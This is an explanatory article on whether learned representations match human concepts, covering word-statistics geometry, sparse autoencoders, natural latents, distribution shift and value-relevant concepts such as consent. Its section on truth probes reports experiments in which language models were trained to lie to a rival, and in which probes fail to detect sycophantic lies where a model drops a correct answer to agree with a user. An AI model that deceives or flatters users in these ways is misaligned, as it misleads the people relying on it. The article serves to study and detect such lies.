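A similar analysis may apply to language models, although they predict the next token instead of factorizing a table of pairs. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified model of this prediction task and also describes concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics.

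### Months in a circle

Several groups have found that in the activity of large language models, the months form a circle, historical years form a curve, and a linear decoder can recover the latitude and longitude of named places. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived all three results from word counts.

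How often two months occur together in text depends mostly on the time between them. So M has the same form as the covariance matrix of images whose statistics are the same at every position, and its eigenvectors are waves for the same reason. The strongest are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. If M falls off exponentially with the time between months, the wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + π²n²σ²), where σ is the decay time in half-years. With σ = 1, the wave with two cycles per year is about half as strong as the wave with one, so it adds ripples to the circle. Years form an open curve instead of a closed one because they don't repeat in a cycle.

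The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activity of a large language model. The researchers also erased every co-occurrence of one month with another from a matrix of 25,000 words. The embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order, which showed that the circle depends little on how often months appear with one another. The experiment left out May, which has other meanings.

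They attribute this to the thousands of other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August", so the months keep their places relative to these words. The eigenvalues that represent the time of year grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas erasing the entries for pairs of months changes only 144 cells out of 625 million. Adding a few highly seasonal words to the months restored the circle, but adding number words did not. Analogies also survive the removal of all the word pairs involved, and *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that explains why.

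This is a stronger kind of evidence than agreement between finished models, because the theory starts from the data and predicts the feature. But the theory has been proved only for word embeddings. In large language models, the evidence is that the shapes match, and those models also use context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer, which fixed word vectors can't explain. The theory covers concepts that vary continuously or have two values, but does not yet explain the geometry of hierarchies such as animal, dog and poodle.

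### Sparse coding inside a language model

For most other concepts, researchers have no such prediction and must search the network's activity for features. Their usual tool, the sparse autoencoder, applies sparse coding to this activity instead of to images. If h is the activity of one layer, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training reduces |h − ĥ|², in many versions with an added penalty on z. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the layer's activity and plays the part of a basis function in Olshausen and Field's model. The main difference is that the autoencoder computes its coefficients in one step, while their model searches for the best ones for each image. In the popular TopK version, σ keeps the k largest coefficients and no penalty on z is needed.

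Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features are reproducible. They trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They then matched the features one-to-one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained on the small model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

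Agreement between runs depended a good deal on the settings. Larger autoencoders agreed less, and those trained longer agreed more. Autoencoders with an absolute-value penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small autoencoders with that penalty found that they shared over 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the training objective. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem does not rule this out.

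Some of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words. But a feature that is easy to describe isn't necessarily something the language model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) found that the usual automatic interpretability scores can also be high for networks with random weights.

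These results provide little evidence about whether text forces features on language models, because the language model was the same in every run and only the autoencoders used to measure its features varied. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined this variation more closely in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, when features were matched only by their decoder directions. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never.

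The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features' directions differed between runs, but together they covered much the same subspace of the layer's activity. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that many of them are different choices of axes within the same subspace, as with Gaussian sources.

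### No natural list of features

Changing the size of an autoencoder also changes its features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a canonical list of features, meaning a unique and complete list of indivisible parts. They compared GPT-2 autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features by moving features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the autoencoder with 768 had nothing similar.

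Other features in the larger autoencoder repeated what the smaller one already represented, often as combinations, which the sparsity penalty encourages. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the input is a blue square. Two separate features need coefficients of 1 each, for an absolute-value penalty of 2. A single "blue square" feature needs one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, six features would describe every input, but a large autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning all nine combinations.

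To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 directions of the first. It broke a direction for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. On average it used about four features per direction and explained 55% of the variance, which leaves much of the larger autoencoder unexplained. Still, the parts resembled the features of small autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2. Whether Einstein counts as one feature or several therefore depends on a resource limit, the number of available features.

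### Matching features across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two language models and paired the autoencoder features whose activity correlated most. They discarded duplicate matches, pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and pairs with no top word in common. This usually left about 20% of the pairs. They then tested whether the paired features had similar geometric relations within each model.

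For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a canonical correlation score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same features at random. The correlation between the two models' tables of distances was only 0.195. As in the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, agreement was much better under flexible maps than on distances. Groups of related features matched too. Between two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings, and features for countries scored 0.72. Between two Gemma models, however, the match for countries was not statistically significant.

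The models in each comparison were close relatives with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The score also describes only the minority of features that passed the filters. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids separate dictionaries by translating the activity of four language models into a shared space and training one sparse autoencoder on all of them. Each input activates 32 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features. For any two models, about 24 of the 32 were the same, which gives an overlap of about 0.6 when the number of features in both sets is divided by the number in either. The overlap was just as high for a fifth model that the autoencoder was not trained on. Some of this agreement may come from the translation, as with model stitching.

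Activity does seem to need translating between models, even between copies of the same model. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, applied an autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia-70m to copies that differed only in their random seed. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activity. When one copy's activity was first rotated to best match the other's, the autoencoder explained between 85% and 99% of the variance.

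This would fit the theory of word embeddings, which fixes vectors only up to a rotation. But McCann also reports that the unrotated feature directions of different copies had an average best cosine similarity above 0.9, and that the rotations between copies looked completely random. These findings are hard to reconcile, because in a space of 512 dimensions a randomly rotated direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with its best match among tens of thousands. The improvement after rotation is more credible than the claim that the rotations are random.

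### Does superposition hide agreement?

Defenders of universality can reply that much of the disagreement comes from superposition, because two networks can mix the same features differently in their units. If one network's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and another's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, then even the best-matched units share only one of their two features. With equal weights and independent features, the correlation between those units is 0.5, although the networks represent the same features.

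Longon and colleagues recovered nearly perfect agreement between artificial networks by replacing their units with sparse autoencoder features. The same method had smaller effects in real vision networks. It raised the matching score between the deep layers of networks trained from different seeds, and the accuracy with which a network's activity predicted human brain responses. The method works only if the networks share features. When the artificial networks had just 8 units for 64 features, each seed kept a different selection of features, and the method lowered the matching score.

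For language models, the reply is partly convincing. Comparing single units certainly understates agreement, and the reproducible subspaces in GPT-2 suggest that comparing single autoencoder features does too. But the reply doesn't show that every mismatch hides agreement. An autoencoder that gives different features on every run is unreliable for identifying which features two models share, and most features in Lan and colleagues' comparison were filtered out. The evidence so far is stronger for agreement on subspaces and on relations between common concepts than for agreement on individual features.

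### Word vectors and human judgments

Human ratings provide a more direct test of whether text statistics lead to human concepts. Two standard collections, MEN and WordSim353, contain 3,000 and 353 pairs of words that people have rated for how closely they are related. Researchers compute the similarity of each pair's vectors and correlate it with the ratings. In their 2025 study, Karkada and colleagues obtained these correlations for vectors learned from the same Wikipedia text:

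| Method | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Fit to M | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Fit to log ratios, negative values set to 0 | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Fit to log ratios | 0.448 | 0.221 |

A table of word counts therefore contains much of what people know about which things belong together, and a model can extract it without pictures, a body or human ratings. A correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half the variance unexplained, and some of that comes from disagreement among the raters. The last row shows again that the counts alone are not enough, because a model with a poorly weighted objective loses most of the match with people.

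The third method nearly matched word2vec on both sets of ratings but solved only 50.6% of the analogies, compared with word2vec's 68.0%. Two representations can therefore match human judgments of relatedness about equally well but arrange the concepts differently.

Text carries some of the structure of human perception. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 and 2026 that language models also represent colour, temperature and age in orderly shapes, with hues arranged in a circle like the colour wheel. A model trained only on text receives no visual input, so it must have learned this arrangement from how people with colour vision write.

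Relatedness is a weak test for concepts that matter morally. "Consent" and "refusal" are closely related words, and a model could match human ratings of such pairs well without being able to tell which one a situation involves.

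## Value-relevant concepts under distribution shift

Consent is a value-relevant concept, meaning that a person or machine has to apply it correctly to respect a human value. A machine can fail at this because it lacks the concept, or because it has a similar concept with a different boundary, such as one that counts every spoken "yes" as consent. It may also draw the boundary exactly where people do but ignore it when it acts, like a fraudster who knows the victim has not understood the contract.

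These failures need different tests. If researchers can decode a distinction from a network's activity, the network at least has the information. They have to compare the network's judgments with people's on difficult cases to find where it draws the boundary, and observe its behavior to learn whether it acts on the concept. Difficult cases are often rare in training and become common only after a distribution shift, a change from the inputs a learner was trained on to the inputs it later receives.

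### From shared concepts to shared values

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), has argued that machines will probably share many human concepts. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis, where an abstraction is a short summary of a complicated system. The argument that this would also lead machines to share human values has four premises:

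- The information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much less than a full description of the system.
- A wide variety of learners will use roughly the same summaries as people.
- Human values concern things that these summaries describe.
- Training makes a machine pursue those things, and not something else that fitted the training data equally well.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* defines the hypothesis as the claims about summaries and learners. Wentworth extends these claims to values in *Alignment By Default*, where his main example is a tree. The exact positions of a tree's molecules are almost useless for predicting anything far away, because random motion in the air wipes out their effects. A learner that can't track every molecule therefore does better to represent the tree as a whole.

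However, how much detail is relevant depends on distance. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. A learner's body and purposes help determine the distances at which it needs predictions, which supports Bosch and colleagues' Umwelt view. Most systems have short summaries at the distances people care about, but this is an observation rather than a theorem. The evidence that different learners find the same summaries is strongest for common things. Vision networks share some dimensions for kinds of object, and language models share some features for common concepts, but many of their other features do not match.

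Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural concept even though evolution assembled them from a jumble of useful habits, since trees are also a jumble and "tree" is still a good summary. He expects people to have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, so a learner with a good model of people would represent their values as one part of it. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would represent human values in some simple form.

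This comparison ignores the difference between the things people value and the values themselves. A child's health is a state of the world that people can check in many ways. Whether an inheritance has been divided justly depends partly on instincts and customs that no one could discover by studying the inheritance. A learner could therefore have good concepts of all the things people value without having their concept of justice. This objection is weaker for language models, because people's instincts and customs influence the text these models learn from.

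Wentworth is least confident about the step from having the concept to pursuing it. Ratings and any other data on what people want are only a proxy for their values. A system that already represents human values could use that representation to predict the ratings, but it could also learn to predict the raters, including their mistakes. Wentworth's hope requires data that are good enough to point to the values but too noisy for the system to learn how the ratings came about, and he warns that there may be no such data. He gave this step a 10 to 20% chance of working if the system does represent human values simply, and the whole path about a 10% chance. More capable systems can probably model raters better, which would make suitable data harder to find.

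### When one learner's concept must exist in another

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when two learners must share a concept. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a probability model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observations with hidden variables, called latents, and Alice's latents may be completely different from Bob's. The theorem has three conditions:

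- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every pair of observations.
- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Alice's latent, and also given Bob's.
- **Redundancy:** Either observation alone is enough to work out Alice's latent.

A natural latent is one that satisfies mediation and redundancy. If Alice's latent is natural and the learners agree on the observables, her latent is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew Bob's could in principle work out hers. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent. Any sizeable part of the gas is enough to determine it, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant parts are practically independent.

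The idea of the proof is that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain everything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because each observation alone determines it. The guarantee also requires this redundancy. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if X₁ alone determines it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

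The theorem also covers approximate cases, with errors measured in bits. If mediation by Bob's latent holds to within ε₁ bits, and each observation alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. Alice's latent is whether the first batch had more heads or more tails, and Bob's is the coin's bias. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, so the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

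The guarantee weakens quickly if single observations are unreliable. Suppose Alice's latent is a yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely, and each observation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it wrongly. Each observation leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and the limit is 0.16 bits out of 1. With a 10% error rate, the limit is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing. Combining many observations into two large batches can help, as it does for the coin.

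Value-relevant concepts may not meet these conditions. For example, suppose the concept is a patient's consent to an operation, X₁ is the signed form, and X₂ is what the patient says about the operation the next day. Neither reliably shows whether the patient understood the risks and felt free to refuse. A long record of the patient's conversations with the doctor might, but most decisions leave no such record.

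Even when the theorem applies, the function from Bob's latent to Alice's may be impossible to compute in practice. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse, and Bob's latent could contain all the information in Alice's, scrambled by such a function. Defenders of natural abstractions accept that a full theory would also have to cover how learners encode information.

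The result also depends on how the learners divide the world into observations. Suppose two particles are always either both near +5 or both near −5. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so the side is redundant. If we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and separation, the side is no longer redundant, because the separation is always close to 0 and only the midpoint shows the side. Midpoints and separations are standard descriptions in physics, and a language model receives pieces of text, not regions of space, so the locality of physical influences may not lead learners to divide the world into small neighbouring regions.

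Agreement and redundancy hold only for a particular distribution, which is the main limitation under distribution shift. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across photographs of its parts as long as each bicycle has one colour. Once two-coloured bicycles become common, a learner can no longer infer the colour of the mudguards from the frame. The theorem then can't guarantee that two learners who used to agree on what counts as "a red bicycle" will still agree.

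### How far apart shift can drive two learners

A short calculation limits how much two learners can disagree after a shift. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in training and q(x) its probability later. Suppose the learners give different answers on a set D of inputs, which makes up a share d of the training distribution. If no input has become more than w times as common, then q(x) ≤ w·p(x), and their later disagreement is

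Σ q(x) ≤ w · Σ p(x) = w·d,

where both sums cover the inputs in D. If they disagree on 1% of training inputs and w is 20, they can later disagree on at most 20%. They reach this limit only if every input they disagree on has become 20 times as common. For inputs that never occurred in training, p(x) is 0 and there is no limit. The calculation also applies when one of the learners is a person.

Suppose a machine has to learn from records of sales calls whether the customer consented. One cue is that the customer said yes. The other is that the customer understood the offer and felt free to decline. The cues agree in 99% of the training cases, so a learner that uses the first cue and a learner that uses the second disagree in 1% of them. Later, many customers are confused or pressured, and the cues agree in only 50% of cases. Cases in which the cues differ are now 50 times as common, so the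 learners disagree in 50% of cases, which is exactly the limit. If people judge consent by the second cue, the accuracy of the learner that uses the first falls from 99% to 50%, while the other learner's accuracy stays at 100%.

Training may not reveal which cue is right. In a random sample of 100 cases, the chance that the cues never differ is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). A sample of 1,000 contains about ten cases where they differ, which could be enough to identify the right cue if the labels are correct. But if the people who label the calls also go by the spoken yes, the machine will learn the wrong concept from those ten cases.

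A machine can also cause a shift through its own choices. Suppose it generates 20 independent plans and carries out the one it judges least harmful. If it misjudges 1% of plans, and these always look least harmful to it, the chance that it picks one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. With 500 plans, the chance is over 99%. A concept accurate enough to judge typical plans may therefore be too inaccurate to choose the best of many.

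### The same training, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that even networks with identical training can behave differently after a distribution shift. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on new data from the training distribution.

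With underspecification, the data allow a good solution, but chance can determine whether training finds it. This differs from a flaw in the data that misleads every learner in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink did help to predict the diagnosis in those data, so any network trained to predict as well as possible would use it.

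In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

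They also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. On the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of the ObjectNet ones. For BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million images, disagreement rose from 9.4% to 25.3%. Some of this increase reflects more mistakes, because ResNet-50 was right about only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs, and two copies that are both wrong can give different answers.

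Such differences can matter for fairness and safety. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed only in the random starting weights of their last training stage. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated on the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration differed clearly on a fifth. How much language models of the time relied on gender stereotypes also varied substantially with the random seed, although their accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.

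These are old networks, and BiT's lower disagreement suggests that more training data and larger models help. Recent experiments on truth and lying show that the underlying problem also affects the tools researchers use to read concepts from newer models.

### Truth probes and new kinds of lies

Researchers hope to detect lies with probes, usually linear decoders, that read from a network's activity whether a statement is true. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied what he calls perfect aliasing, in which two cues agree on every training example. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are therefore always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals. A probe trained only on ally trials could be reading either one.

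After training that rewarded it for playing this game, Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival in every test. The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained only on trials with allies averaged 0.006 on rival trials, so they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activity, so the model still had the information about the true bit when it lied about it.

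The second set of probes had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so the improvement doesn't come only from separating the cues. The bit was also written in the prompt, and the probes may have read a retained copy. The result shows that the information was available, but it doesn't show that the model believed anything.

Perfect aliasing does not determine how a probe will score on new trials. Jayabahu trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same game with different training settings. The ally-only probe scored 0.056 for the version that always lied to rivals and 0.815 for the version that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. In another experiment, two probes that differed only in the prompt used to train them were both perfect on new ally trials, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

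In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using a wider range of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. The ethical statements concerned acts that people generally recognise as right or wrong, such as giving a jury correct information. Probes trained on one type of statement worked well on the others, which is encouraging evidence that at least some moral distinctions are stable.

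The same probes did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model dropped its original answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They also failed when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this case, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the statements broke the user's instruction. Not everyone would call that lying, so this failure is partly a disagreement about the concept.

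A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so the network did contain a direction that worked across the board. The narrower probes had missed it. Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) from its similarity to a probe trained on the new data, calculated as

(a·Σb) / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb)),

where a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Ordinary cosine similarity, which leaves out Σ, predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56).

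The formula also shows how a distribution shift can make two similar probes diverge. Suppose their weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the data vary with variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The similarity is 0.99/1.01, or 0.98, so the probes rank inputs almost identically. If the shift raises the variance along the second axis to 1, the similarity falls to 0 even though the weights are the same.

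Further training can also change the network's representations. Probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the version further trained as a chatbot. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chatbots flatter users more than base models do.

They also found that the network may not use the most general direction. Pushing its activity along directions specific to one type of truth raised its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but pushing it along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. A probe can therefore read a concept well from a direction that contributes little to the network's behaviour.

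Smaller changes in the text can also make probes fail. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that truth probes in medical question answering mostly kept working when the style changed but failed on negated statements and on text from a different collection, even when both collections consisted of exam questions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also cites work on strategic deception in which probes did well in several settings but were not yet robust.

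### Learning values from human-like similarities

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like representations help a machine learn human values from a limited number of rated actions. They reasoned that a learner judges a new action by its similarity to actions it already knows. Suppose a robot has learned only that stealing candy has a score of −10. If it rates stealing a bicycle as 0.9 similar to stealing candy, it predicts a score of −9 for stealing the bicycle. If it rates the similarity as 0.2, it predicts −2 and is more likely to steal the bicycle.

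The researchers used descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and compassion, and judged how similar the actions were. The researchers also obtained a table of similarities from each of about 20 language models. A simple learning program used one of these tables to predict ratings, much as a reward model predicts people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. The program trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, choosing among them and receiving a rating at each step, then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

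Language models with more human-like similarities generally chose better among the new actions. The correlation between human-likeness and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. When the researchers counted only the similarities between familiar and new actions, these correlations rose to 0.77, 0.60 and 0.57. This fits their theory that errors in those similarities harm generalization most.

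A control experiment showed that the choice of similarities matters. With human similarities, the program chose an action with a morality rating below 50 about 38 times in 1,000 steps. With similarities based on the length of the descriptions, it did so 594 times.

The results during learning were weaker. Programs with more human-like similarities chose actions with slightly higher morality ratings on average, but they also chose immoral actions slightly more often (a correlation of 0.14). When large language models made the choices themselves, they rarely chose immoral actions, and the correlation between human-likeness and average rating was only 0.10.

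The new actions also came from the same collection as the familiar ones, so the experiment tests generalization to new examples more than distribution shift. In the consent example, a machine's similarities among ordinary sales calls could closely match people's, and it could still misjudge calls with confused customers. Its judgment of those calls depends on whether it represents them as more similar to ordinary sales or to fraud.

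### When people disagree

One of Wynn and colleagues' ten scales was how difficult an action is. On this scale, human-like similarities did not significantly improve choices among the new actions. The researchers suspect this is because difficulty depends on each person's abilities, so there is no shared human concept for the program to learn.

Averaging people's ratings can hide such disagreement. If ten people rate an action 0 and ten rate it 100, the average is 50, the same as if all twenty had rated it 50. A machine trained on the averages would learn that the action is moderately acceptable, even when no rater thinks so. Wynn and colleagues also note that their raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, who can't represent everyone.

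The limit on disagreement after a shift also applies to people. If two people disagree about 2% of familiar cases and those cases become 20 times as common, they will disagree about 40% of cases. They may never have noticed that their concepts differed. For example, American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned the space above the land to an indefinite height. Before aeroplanes, people had little reason to ask whether this included the right to forbid flights overhead. Once aeroplanes existed, earlier use of the word "ownership" could not settle the question, so the law had to change.

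When two people give different answers, a machine must disagree with at least one of them. If they differ on 40% of cases, the machine must disagree with at least one of them on 20% or more of all cases. A fairer test therefore compares the machine's disagreement with people to people's disagreement with one another. If the machine differs from each person about as much as they differ from each other, its concept may fall within the normal human range. If it differs much more, or differs on cases where people agree, its concept is probably not the human one.

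### Which concepts should be more stable

None of these experiments compares a range of value-relevant concepts under the same realistic shift, so any ranking of their stability is an inference. The theorem on natural latents suggests that a concept should be more stable if many separate pieces of evidence each reveal it. The two-cue example suggests that the training data should also include correctly labeled cases in which that evidence conflicts. A concept should also be more stable if people agree about most new cases and later training does not reward the machine for misapplying it.

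By these criteria, severe physical injury should be one of the more stable concepts. A person's appearance, behaviour, own account and medical records can all reveal it, and human writing contains plenty of misleading cases, such as stage blood and injuries that don't hurt at first. The general concept of harm should be less stable. For example, if a chemical slightly raises the risk of cancer decades later, most of the usual evidence is missing, and people disagree about how much risk counts as harm.

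Some parts of honesty are probably more stable than others. The concept of factual accuracy should carry over fairly well from one subject to another, as it did among Ying and colleagues' five types. Judging whether a statement misleads someone also requires knowing what that person expects. Machines may have more trouble with this, especially if training rewards them for telling users what they want to hear.

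It is harder to predict whether humans and neural networks will form the same concept of consent. Consent depends on what a person understands and how free they are to refuse, and a single observation rarely reveals either. But laws, novels and news reports describe many cases in which someone said yes under pressure or without knowing the facts, so a language model has a lot of evidence that saying yes is not enough. The concept should be least stable where technology creates new questions, such as whether agreeing to a recording also means agreeing to let a company train a copy of one's voice.

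Fairness is likely to be among the least stable value-relevant concepts. Dividing something equally, by need or by contribution gives the same result when people have equal needs and have contributed equally. When needs or contributions differ, the three rules conflict, and people disagree about which to follow.

To test this ranking, researchers could collect cases where each concept's usual cues conflict, ask many people to judge them, and keep the individual answers instead of averaging them. They could then measure separately whether a model's activity distinguishes the cases, whether its judgments fall within the range of human answers, and whether it acts on those judgments when it has a reason not to.
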